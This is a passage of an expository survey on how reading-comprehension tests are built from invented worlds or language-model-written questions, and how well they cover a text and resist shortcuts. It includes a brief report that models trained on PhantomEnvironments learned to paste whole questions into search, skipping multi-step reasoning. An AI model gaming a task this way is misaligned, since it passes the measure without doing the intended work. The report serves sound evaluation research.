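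Training T5 on every possible question about location raised its score on the mixture to only 71.6%. Training it on more varied stories, with less than a tenth as many questions, raised the score to 95.8%. On a mixture of 12 tasks, T5 scored only 84.8% after the more varied training. It often answered "Where is Mary?" correctly but got the equivalent yes-or-no question wrong, which suggests that it had learned the question forms separately instead of building one model of where Mary was.

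Tamari and colleagues also compared how 20 systems rank on bAbI and on the human-written SQuAD questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.40 and 0.08 for the original tasks, but 0.92 for the seven-task mixture. The higher correlation is better evidence of validity, but it is weaker than it looks because half of the systems were pre-trained on large amounts of text, and any test that separates this half from the other would correlate with SQuAD. Researchers had also found regularities in the original data that let systems answer some questions without using the whole item.

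### PhantomWiki

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a collection of encyclopedia-style articles about invented people. The program builds family trees by repeatedly choosing a person and adding a parent or child. It then adds friendships between random pairs of people and gives everyone a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into short articles, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles but found factual errors in the results.

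The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences from parts. In simplified form:

- A question is "Who is R?"
- R is "the [relation] of R", or a name.

Because R can contain another R, the grammar produces both "Who is the friend of David?" and "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules add questions about jobs and hobbies, and questions that begin "How many". The grammar generates every form up to a chosen depth, which gives 50 forms in the published tests. A logic program then finds all the correct answers, using definitions such as a nephew being the son of a sibling. A designer can create a new world for every test, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

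In principle, questions from this grammar can cover nearly everything in the articles. But the articles give people relatives, jobs and hobbies without including any events or motives, so even full coverage would test little. The share of facts covered also shrinks as the world grows, because a test has only 500 questions, while a world of 5,000 people has 15,000 jobs, hobbies and birth dates, plus all the relationships.

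The questions were hard for the models of early 2025. In a world of 50 people, with every article in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step, the F1 scores were 52.4 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 50.7 for GPT-4o, 48.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and 34.6 for Gemini-1.5-Flash. With 500 people, GPT-4o's score fell to 41.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's to 19.7. The articles for a world of 5,000 people did not fit in the prompt, and GPT-4o scored 36.9 when it could search for articles while answering.

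The models were nearly perfect on questions that took few steps and did worse with each additional step. The sentences are equally easy throughout, so the low averages mostly reflect long chains of steps and the difficulty of finding the right article, rather than trouble understanding what an article says.

### SynthWorlds and the knowledge advantage gap

PhantomWiki's simple templates keep its facts correct but make the text unlike what people normally read. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a connected set of facts in Wikidata and creates two versions of the same world. One version keeps the real names, while the other changes Geoffrey Hinton to Caleb Ardent, Toronto to Metrovale and the University of Toronto to the University of Metrovale. A language model writes the articles from the invented version, and a program then swaps the real names back in. Apart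 from the names, the two collections have the same sentences, 161,000 facts and 1,200 multi-hop questions, which follow fixed patterns in the graph of facts.

The difference between a model's scores measures how much it gains from what it already knows about the real names. Gu and colleagues call this the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

where P is performance on each version. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking, under four conditions:

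- Without any articles, the models scored about 20 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one, a gap of about 20 points.
- When they searched for articles once before answering, both scores rose but the gap widened, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini.
- When they alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points smaller for GPT-5-mini than it had been without any articles.
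- When they received the necessary articles along with some irrelevant ones, they did equally well on both versions or slightly better on the invented one.

Only the last condition is an ordinary reading test, and the gap disappeared there. Knowing the real names helped the models answer from memory and find the right articles, but it didn't help them use the articles once they had them. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can even distract a model from the text.

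Renaming also solves a problem with the numbered markers in the CNN questions, which don't show what kind of thing they stand for. The name Metrovale still sounds like a city. A reader can use general knowledge, such as that hospitals employ doctors, but not prior knowledge of a particular city. For the passage about Ana and Tom, propositions 17 to 20 would still be useful if Lisbon were renamed. However, what the questions cover still depends on the facts in Wikidata.

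### Whether training in invented worlds improves reading of real text

If bAbI-style tasks share skills with real reading, practising on them should help models read real text. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They trained small language models on 10,000 questions from one of four generators: PhantomWiki, arithmetic word problems, puzzles about family relationships, and puzzles about who is lying. They rewarded the models for each correct final answer, then gave them 500 questions from each of five multi-hop tests based on Wikipedia, with the relevant paragraphs and some irrelevant ones in the prompt.

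Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on real questions by 56% to 131%. None of the invented facts could help with those questions, so the model must have learned something more general. To test whether it had only learned to present its answers in the required format, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward for the format alone. Qwen3-0.6B's scores hardly changed, so format doesn't explain its improvement. But Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 2 to 43 on HotpotQA, whose questions typically combine two Wikipedia paragraphs. Much of that model's apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from following instructions better.

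Training on real questions still worked better, but people have to write those questions. The invented worlds cost almost nothing to generate, and scores rose steadily as the models trained on more questions.

A second study, *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), placed PhantomWiki articles behind a search engine and trained four models on about 55,000 questions. Instead of being given paragraphs to read, each model saw only the question and had to decide what to look up. The results date from September 2026 and are the newest found for this kind of generator. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four models.

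| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 44.7 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 39.1 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 40.6 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 35.4 |

Training in the invented worlds closed the knowledge advantage gap on SynthWorlds for this model and for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but left Phi-4-mini's gap at 7 to 8 points. Training Qwen2.5-3B on real Wikipedia questions widened its gap from 8 points to 11. These models are small and far weaker than the leading ones, and the study doesn't show whether a leading model would benefit.

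Both studies are good evidence that practice with invented facts teaches models to combine real ones, but much weaker evidence that a PhantomWiki score measures reading comprehension. Training on arithmetic also raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on HotpotQA, from 36 to 48, so a task can improve reading scores without being a good test of reading. The real-world tests are narrow, since they mostly ask for a name or a short fact at the end of a chain. An improvement on them doesn't show that a model has become better at understanding why something happened.

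A model can score higher than another on a generated test but do worse on real text. Kabra, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B to imitate worked solutions to the arithmetic problems. It then solved 77% of new problems, compared with 65% for the version trained with rewards. On HotpotQA, however, the model that imitated solutions scored 40, while the one trained with rewards scored 48.

Harder questions didn't always require more reading. In one version of PhantomEnvironments, the program added conditions to the chain of relationships in a question, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The models learned to paste the whole question into the search engine, where the rare details brought up the right articles. They no longer broke the question into steps, and they did worse on real text than models trained on chains without added conditions.

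## Questions chosen by a language model

A language model can ask about causes, times, motives and things a passage only implies, so none of the ceilings calculated so far for the passage about Ana and Tom applies to it. Coverage depends on which questions the model tends to ask. Nobody has written down a rule for this, so researchers have to find out by collecting the questions and comparing them with the text.

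The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into chunks short enough for a prompt.
2. The prompt asks a model for questions about the chunk, sometimes with examples or a list of question types.
3. The same model or another one answers each question from the chunk.
4. A filter, often a further model acting as a judge, removes questions that are unclear or that the text doesn't answer. Sometimes people check the rest.

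*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this to test models' knowledge of seven industries. A script split documents at their headings, and a model then selected "the most informative and knowledge-dense content", such as conclusions and key process steps. Another model wrote four questions about each of 12,151 texts, one each for memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of the 48,604 questions, and human reviewers removed another 2,222, including 745 that only someone with the document at hand could answer. They removed those 745 because the test is about knowledge rather than reading. These checks can't recover facts that the first model left out.

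A model prompted for five questions about Ana and Tom might generate questions on when Ana left, why she left, where she took the contract, what Tom found at the office and what Ana asked him for. These test propositions 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 11, or 30% of the list. Fifty more questions could cover the other 14 propositions, or they could include ten versions of the same question about the heating.

### Where the questions fall

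*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a text a language model's questions cover. The questions were meant for training other models, but a test generator could produce them in the same way. The study used three collections of text: one research paper of about 20,000 tokens, the clinical records of ten patients (114,000 tokens), and 16 research papers (98,000 tokens). A program repeatedly picked a random stretch of text and gave it to one of two models, Qwen3-4B or the larger Qwen3-32B, with one of five kinds of prompt. The prompts asked for a factual question, a request for a summary, a request to put information into a format such as JSON, a practical use of the information, or an opening for a creative conversation.

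This produced about 4,000 requests for the single paper and 65,000 for each of the longer collections. For each request, Qwen3-32B then copied out the shortest pieces of text that the request depended on, up to three. Coverage is the share of the text that lies in at least one such piece.

| Collection | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One research paper | 93.0–94.2% |
| Clinical records | 75.5–86.4% |
| 16 research papers | 78.4–81.6% |

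Most of this coverage came from early requests, and later ones mostly reused the same text. In the longer collections, 14% to 25% of the text supported no requests, even though there was more than one request for every two tokens. Even among requests from a single kind of prompt, much of the text was either unused or used many times.

The percentages are high partly because the program gives the model random stretches of the document, so the model only chooses what to ask about within each stretch. The percentages also measure how much of the text is covered, so a request to summarise a section can count the section's text as covered without testing any particular statement in it. Some requests were unusable. With the larger model, 1% to 12% had no reliable support in the text, and with the smaller one, up to 14% still contained unfilled placeholders from the prompt.

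Using different prompts helped less than one might expect. Alimaskina and colleagues compared the text covered by each pair of prompts, using the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = (text that both prompts cover) / (text that at least one of them covers)

The overlap score is 1 if two prompts cover the same text and 0 if they share nothing. It averaged 0.55 to 0.68 on the single paper and 0.39 to 0.46 on the longer collections. These scores are weaker evidence of shared preferences than they look, because prompts that cover most of a text must overlap. If two prompts each covered a random 75% of a document, their expected overlap would be 0.6.

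A small experiment gives better evidence that the models favour some passages over others. In each stretch of the research paper, the researchers picked a short paragraph that didn't stand out and placed a banner above it that read "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT". The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same. The banner's influence was similar to that of the CNN bullet points, but it lacked the editorial judgement that gives those bullet points some value.

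The prompt also partly determines which questions are chosen. Prompts for factual questions instruct the model to include details such as names, titles and dates. These details make the question clear to someone without the text, but the instruction probably also favours facts that come with a name or a date.

#### A table with 600 facts

Counting the facts that a question leaves out is hard in ordinary prose but easier in a table, where each cell holds one fact. Alimaskina and colleagues made a table with 60 rows and 10 columns and had Qwen3-32B generate 5,000 requests with each kind of prompt.

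| Kind of prompt | Cells covered, out of 600 | Requests with no support in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 504 | Under 1% |
| Summary | 385 | 47.8% |
| Reformatting | 187 | 62.9% |
| Practical use | 19 | 56.4% |
| Creative conversation | 0 | 90.4% |

The factual questions covered the most cells, but they still missed 96 of the 600. Picking one cell at random 5,000 times would be expected to miss fewer than one. Part of the gap may come from how the program sampled stretches of the table, but the model clearly chose some cells more often than others. Coverage was still rising at the end, so more questions would have reached more cells.

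A fact's position in a document may also affect whether a model asks about it. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote 20 security questions per document for three documents. Both models took a disproportionate share of their questions from the beginning and end. Three documents are too few to show how general this pattern is, and the most quotable facts may have been in those parts.

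One remedy is to assign each question a target sentence in advance, so that the model doesn't choose what the question covers. But as Alimaskina and colleagues point out, questions tied to one sentence may miss relations between sentences.

### How much of a document one answer uses

Training sets for long documents usually pair a document with a question and a written answer. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 random samples from each of seven such sets, most of them written by language models. They split each document into chunks of at most 1,200 characters, and a model marked the sentences in each chunk that supported part of the answer. The model then connected these sentences and the answer's sentences into a graph of reasoning steps.

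Two of their measures describe how the answer uses the document:

- *Breadth* is the number of separate pieces of the document that the answer uses.
- *Depth* is the number of reasoning steps on the longest path from the evidence to a sentence that answers the question. Sentences that only reword the evidence or an earlier sentence don't count as steps.

"What did Ana do that day?" has high breadth for such a short passage, because the answer uses three of the passage's four sentences. But it has little depth, because the answer only has to list what she did. A written answer to "Who can let Ana back in?" might start from a single piece of text, the locked door, and take two steps, first that Tom has the key and then that he can let her in.

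The median breadth was five pieces of text, and the median depth was two steps. The answer contained only one step in 43.4% of samples and at most two in 82.2%. Breadth and depth were almost uncorrelated (0.070), so requiring evidence from more places doesn't necessarily produce questions that take more reasoning, and vice versa.

These measures describe the answers, so a question might need more reasoning than its answer shows. They seem to describe the answers reliably. Two people checked the graphs for 346 samples, and the stricter checker found at most a minor error in breadth for 99.7% of samples and in depth for 97.4%.

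On average, an answer used 12.1% of the document's chunks. The researchers also estimated how this changes with length:

chunks used ∝ (chunks in the document)^0.15

With an exponent of 0.15, an answer about a document ten times as long uses about 1.4 times as many chunks (10^0.15 ≈ 1.4), whereas an exponent of 1 would mean ten times as many. The share of the document used is therefore about a seventh of the share for the shorter document. In the set with the longest documents, answers used only 2.5% of the chunks.

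A good question about a novel may depend on three pages, so a test with one question per document becomes less representative as the documents get longer, even if every question is excellent.

#### Why 12% and 75 to 94% can both be right

The 12% is the share of a document that one answer uses, while the 75% to 94% is what thousands of requests use together. Chen and colleagues also built two training sets that help connect these figures. In one, each sample had a single question, which used 10.2% of the chunks. In the other, each sample had about five questions on the same document, which together used 51.9%. Their prompt asked for questions that rely on evidence as different as possible, and the evidence for the five questions hardly overlapped.

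Coverage can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of questions at first. It must slow down later as less unused text remains, and the models' preferences slow it further. The two studies also measure coverage differently. Chen and colleagues count a whole chunk as used if one sentence in it supports the answer, while Alimaskina and colleagues count only the supporting words.

For most reading tests, the figure for a few questions is more relevant than the figure for 65,000. MCTest and the CNN and Daily Mail tests, for example, have about four questions per text.

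### Making coverage a target

Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, describe a generator from the company Scale AI that keeps track of coverage as it works. It makes tests for systems that search a company's documents, so it aims to cover a collection rather than a single passage. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the collection and decides on a "lens", which is an instruction for how to interpret each chunk. For engineering documents, the lens might be the requirement that each passage establishes.
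2. Following the lens, a model labels every chunk with concepts. A program links concepts that are similar in meaning, or whose passages refer to each other, and groups them into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, a model looks for passages that could support a question alone, passages that a question could combine, and passages that disagree.
4. A scheduler takes the documents in turn, giving priority to those with few questions so far. It also balances how many steps the questions need and varies the kind of user who might ask them.
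5. A model writes the question and quotes its evidence. A program rejects any quotation that doesn't occur word for word in the source, and another model checks that the evidence is enough to answer the question.

The study measures the results with two figures:

untested-cluster share = clusters with no questions / all clusters

repeated-coverage ratio = documents in at least one cluster with five or more questions / all documents

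A low untested-cluster share means few topics have no questions. A high repeated-coverage ratio means most documents belong to a topic with enough questions to reveal a consistent weakness.

Sharma and colleagues compared their questions with a reference set for each of five collections. People wrote the reference questions for two of them. MiRAGE, another generator, produced those for the legal documents and the regulations. The reference questions for the wiki come from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, for which Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) had models write 500 questions about an invented company.

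| Collection | Untested clusters, reference | Untested clusters, CoverSynth | Repeated coverage, reference | Repeated coverage, CoverSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki | 54% | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Legal documents | 59% | 0% | 99% | 76% |
| IBM support notes | 31% | 18% | 54% | 87% |
| US regulations | 44% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| Company policies | 57% | 2% | 67% | 98% |

The reference sets left between 31% and 59% of the clusters untested, and CoverSynth left fewer in every case. The number of questions doesn't explain this difference, at least for the support notes and company policies. For the policies, CoverSynth's 147 questions left 2% of clusters untested, while 685 human-written questions left 57%.

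But the comparison was uneven. For the wiki, the support notes and the policies, Sharma and colleagues started with documents that the reference questions draw on, then added others, 40% of the final collection, to make searching harder. The reference questions could not test topics that occur only in the added documents. The legal documents and regulations allow a fairer comparison, because both generators wrote about 150 questions and neither was limited in this way.

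On the legal documents, CoverSynth's repeated coverage was worse than MiRAGE's, at 76% against 99%. With a fixed number of questions, a generator can cover many topics or ask several questions about each. MiRAGE's questions missed more than half of the clusters, but the clusters they tested must have included some broad ones with chunks in nearly every document.

Both figures also overstate coverage, because a question that draws on a document counts towards every cluster that contains any chunk of that document. Suppose the story of Ana and Tom were one document in a collection, with chunks in clusters about heating, contracts and keys. A question about the heating would count towards all three clusters, although it tests nothing about the contract or the key.

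The clusters depend on the lens, the labels that a model gives each chunk, and the program's threshold for calling two concepts similar. The generator found 65 clusters in 275 policy documents but 515 in 137 legal documents, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such counts don't measure how complex a subject is. With a lens focused on what each passage requires, the labels might not record why the requirement exists, so a test could leave 0% of clusters untested and still include no question about the reasons. CoverSynth's coverage is the best documented of any generator in this section, but its list of content also comes from a model.

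### Steering with a list of skills

Designers can also give a model a list of abilities to test instead of a list of topics. EnterpriseRAG-Bench sets ten types of question and a number for each, including 175 questions that need one document, 20 about contradictory documents and 20 whose answer is missing from the collection. For the simplest type, a program picks the document, but the model still chooses the fact to ask about.

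Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MRCEval*, apply this idea to reading comprehension. Their list has 13 skills in three groups:

- *Understanding the text*: facts about entities, relations and events, and staying faithful to a passage that contradicts itself, contradicts common knowledge or doesn't contain the answer.
- *Using outside knowledge*: common sense, knowledge of the world and knowledge of a specialist field.
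- *Reasoning*: logic, arithmetic, combining facts, and time.

Most of the 2,103 items reuse questions from existing datasets, including SQuAD and DROP. For several of these datasets, GPT-4o wrote three wrong options to go with the original answer. It wrote the questions themselves only for facts about relations and events, which make up 42 items in the published count, so its role is smaller than the term "generator" suggests.

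Models have more influence on which items remain. Three small models answered each item, and any item that all three got right was left out, whatever its subject. An item with a faulty answer key is likely to be kept, because a model's correct answer will be marked wrong. Ma and colleagues filtered out errors automatically but did no detailed manual check.

The best of the 28 models tested in early 2025 got 59.4% right. Because the questions were filtered for difficulty, as in ReCoRD, this score doesn't show how well a model reads ordinary passages.

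The list ensures that every skill on it is tested, which the older generators could not do, but it doesn't show how much of each passage the questions cover. A passage with one question about arithmetic counts as a test of arithmetic, even though the rest of the passage is unused.

### Whether models leave out the obvious or the difficult

Dunietz and colleagues pointed out that people seldom ask about what seems obvious to them, and a model trained on human writing may omit the same questions. It might also omit questions about what it doesn't understand, which would be worse for a test because those are the questions that it and similar models would get wrong.

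#### Difficult content

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two human-written tests, DROP and CondaQA, from the same kinds of passages. DROP's questions are about quantities, and CondaQA's are about what follows from a negated statement. The researchers refined the prompts over several rounds, kept only the generated questions that one of them judged valid, and gave both versions of each test to five models. The figures for DROP are F1 scores, and those for CondaQA are percentages correct.

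| Model | Quantities, human-written | Quantities, generated | Negation, human-written | Negation, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

The generated questions were easier for every model, although the difference for Llama on negation was negligible. GPT-4o came last on the human-written negation questions and first on the generated ones, so a developer choosing the model with the best negation score would have picked a different model depending on the version used.

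GPT-4-Turbo did not consistently gain more on the easier questions than other companies' models, as it should have if the questions were easier because it avoided what it couldn't understand. On quantities, its score rose by 22.5 points, compared with 24.1 for Llama and 17.9 for Qwen. The models may share the same weaknesses, or the questions may be plainer. Gill and colleagues found that human-written questions on negation tended to be much longer, and they suspect that their step-by-step prompts, which made the questions more valid, also made them easier.

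A model can also write questions that it can't answer reliably, so its understanding doesn't strictly limit the questions it can write. Filtering may be the tighter limit, because a judge that keeps only questions whose answers it can confirm will remove those that are too hard for it. MRCEval's judges instead remove questions that are easy for all of them.

Generated questions can be harder than human-written ones. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor tried to replace 32 quiz and exam questions with ones written by ChatGPT, and students received one version or the other at random. They got 74% of ChatGPT's questions right and 83% of the instructor's, even though ChatGPT's wording was closer to the textbook. The instructor found no acceptable replacement for eight of the 32. Those eight might show what material the model couldn't write good questions about, but one course is too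 little to generalise from.

More deliberate instructions can also make a large difference. On the company policies, every system that Sharma and colleagues tested found all the necessary documents for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of CoverSynth's. Many of CoverSynth's questions draw on several documents, so the gap mainly shows that the information was harder to find, not that the text was harder to understand.

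#### Obvious content

The best evidence on obvious content comes from school reading tests. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, prompted GPT-4o for three types of question about ten short encyclopedia passages:

- *Pronominal bridging* questions require the reader to connect sentences through a word such as "it" or "that".
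- *Text-connecting* questions link two statements in the passage, usually through a noun.
- *Gap-filling* questions require general knowledge. For example, a passage says that white pizza has no tomato sauce, and the reader has to work out why people call it white.

Three experts judged 93.8% of the 357 questions good enough to use in schools, but only 42.6% were of the type requested. With the best prompt, 60% of the gap-filling questions matched the requested type, along with 53.3% of the pronominal bridging questions and 24.1% of the text-connecting ones. About a third (34.8%) were factual questions that needed little or no inference.

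Questions that rely on general knowledge were the easiest for the model to produce, which counts against the idea that a model can't ask about what a passage leaves out because readers already know it. But the prompt requested these questions and gave examples, so the results don't show how often a model would ask them without being asked to. When the model failed to produce the requested kind of question, it often asked about something the passage states outright.

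The type labels are also uncertain. In their first round, the experts agreed on only about 70% of the types, and the researchers themselves found text-connecting questions hard to write. The mix of types was close to that of an existing collection of 192 expert-written questions. However, the model had been asked for equal numbers of three types, so the match depends partly on that request and may not hold for other prompts.

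None of these studies directly measures how often a model fails to ask about obvious facts. The coverage measures in Alimaskina et al. and Chen et al. can't detect this either, because they record which words of the document support a question or answer. The passage about Ana and Tom never states that an unheated office gets cold or that Tom has the key, so a set of questions could draw on every word of the passage without requiring either fact.

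## Whether the questions require the passage and all the steps

A question tests a fact in the passage only if readers need that fact to answer it. Anyone can answer "What do people use to open a locked door?" without reading the passage, although the passage relies on the answer. A knowledge-graph generator could produce the question "In which city did Ana's colleague find an empty office?", which combines three facts. But Lisbon is the only city in the passage, so a reader can answer correctly by looking for a city and ignoring everything else.

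The first question can be answered without the passage, and the second can be answered from the passage without all the intended steps. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a way of answering correctly without the intended understanding. Many generators include some protection against one kind of shortcut or the other.

Requiring the passage and all the steps doesn't improve a test's coverage. For example, "Who can let Ana back in?" requires the passage and several steps, but a test with only that question would cover one of the passage's 20 propositions, that Tom has the key.

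### Training without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked whether five reading tests needed both the passage and the question. They retrained the networks after making one of the two useless. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with random text and, if the network had to pick its answer from the passage, scattered the possible answers through that text. For the passage-only baseline, they kept each passage with its correct answer but paired it with a random question. A network trained this way can learn only patterns that don't depend on the randomized part.

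| Test | Full items | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Who-did-What result is surprising because Onishi and colleagues had removed questions that simple strategies could answer. The network evidently relied on other patterns. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it memorised facts about particular people, since Who-did-What keeps the real names.

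If a network can predict the answer from the passage without seeing the question, the generator must keep asking about the same kind of fact. This seems to happen in bAbI, where passage-only networks scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks. Two of those tasks have yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would do as well, but the networks scored 86% on the task with two supporting facts and 100% on the one about motives. In a story where John is hungry, hunger is presumably the only motive to ask about. On task 18, about which objects fit inside which, networks given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for those given both the passage and the question, probably because the same objects keep the same relative sizes from story to story.

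These comparisons depend on how good the network is. On the bAbI task with three supporting facts, the passage-only network scored 60% and the one with full items only 39%, so the second network had failed to learn the task. The same problem affects Kaushik and Lipton's best-known claim about the Children's Book Test, that the last of the 20 sentences is often as useful as all of them:

| Class of missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
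|---|---|---|
| Names | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common nouns | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verbs | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Prepositions | 34.1% | 37.9% |

This network hardly used the story to answer questions about names. The stronger network in the first table scored 24 points higher on names when it had the story, and people in the original study scored almost 30 points higher. The last-sentence result therefore shows only that a weak reader can ignore the first 19 sentences.

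Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze tests they examined, and they attribute this to its numbered markers. This finding and the hand analysis in which only two of 100 CNN questions required several sentences can both be right, because removing a whole article shows only that some of it is necessary, not how much. If one sentence out of 30 contains the answer, a network without the article does as badly as it would if the question required all 30.

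They also warn that many researchers can end up using a program-generated cloze test even though no one has spent much time reading the questions.

### Multi-hop questions that take one step

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests whether multi-hop questions need more than one step. It uses a network that compares the question with each sentence separately and picks the sentence most likely to contain the answer. The network can't combine sentences because it never processes two of them together.

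The network picked a correct sentence for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, where random picks would have been right about 6% of the time. On SQuAD, which has few multi-hop questions, it reached 88.0%. One HotpotQA question asks in what city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The reader is meant to learn first that the family's company is the Oberoi Group, but another sentence describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which matches the question closely enough to find the answer without that step. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that the method can overstate the problem, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the network doesn't have to choose between them.

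WikiHop questions often didn't need the passage either. A network given only the query and the candidate answers got 59.7% right, while three published systems that used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question about a man's employer, only one candidate is an organisation he could have worked for. This clue is separate from the document-cue shortcut and disappears when placeholders replace the candidates' names.

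Adding a list of possible answers to HotpotQA also made many of its questions answerable without the passage. With ten options per question, a network that did not see the passage scored 68.0%, and two that did scored 70.0% and 68.8%. The nine wrong options were entities picked at random from the documents, so more plausible ones would probably have widened the gap.

#### Questions that people wrote

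People wrote the HotpotQA questions after reading two Wikipedia paragraphs, so automatic generation can't be the only reason some questions don't require all the steps. The test mixes the two necessary paragraphs with eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. They kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This method reached an F1 score of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public ranking.

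People also did nearly as well without one of the two paragraphs a question was meant to require. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions that linked two paragraphs through a shared entity. The students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of those two. The researchers then worked out by hand what 100 such questions required.

| What a reader needs | Questions |
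|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offers another answer of the right kind | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8 |
| Nothing would help: the listed answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

The largest group has the same problem as the question about Lisbon. One question asks what government position a certain film's lead actress held, but only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any, so a reader can answer without working out who starred in the film. The number of steps required therefore depends on the passage as well as the question. For example, if Ana's café were in Porto, a reader of the Lisbon question would at least have to choose between two cities.

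Stronger distractors made the questions only somewhat harder to answer without combining paragraphs. When Min and colleagues used eight distractor paragraphs that their network had wrongly ranked highly, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After training on similar distractors, it recovered to 60.1, still without combining paragraphs. Questions that compare two things were harder to answer this way. On those that required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the network did little better than chance.

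A generator can also make multi-hop questions from written rules, as in 2WikiMultihopQA. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) argues that many questions in this collection require several steps because a single-step network scored 8.7 points lower on it than on HotpotQA. This argument is weak because many HotpotQA questions require only one step.

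### Making each step depend on the last

MuSiQue tries to guarantee every step in advance. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, assembled multi-hop questions from single-hop ones that already existed in five collections based on Wikipedia:

1. A program finds pairs in which the answer to the first question is a name that occurs in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and the other question is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
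2. It drops the pair if trained networks can answer the first question without its paragraph.
3. It hides the linking name, which leaves "Who succeeded …?", and adds nine distractors to the second question's paragraph. If the networks can still find the answer, it drops the pair.
4. It joins the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps.
5. It separates training from test questions so that they share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph.
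6. It adds distractors until the passage has 20 paragraphs. These come from other questions' supporting paragraphs, so they look like paragraphs that could contain an answer.
7. Paid workers check the links and write each combination as one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

The filters approximate two conditions. Write qᵢ for a single-hop question, aᵢ for its answer, C for the passage and M for the networks' prediction. Then

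M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden, C) ≠ aᵢ whenever step i depends on step j

M(qᵢ, no passage) ≠ aᵢ for every step i

Trivedi and colleagues also explain why questions with more steps need more protection against shortcuts. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. It gets all k steps right with probability at most pᵏ, but the shortcut succeeds with probability r regardless of k, so adding steps favors the shortcut. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, taking every step works better than the shortcut for a two-step question (0.81) but worse for a four-step one (0.66).

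The filtering had a large effect. The table compares systems that lack something they should need, using F1 scores.

| What the system has | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one paragraph that it selects | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The passage without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question without the passage | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

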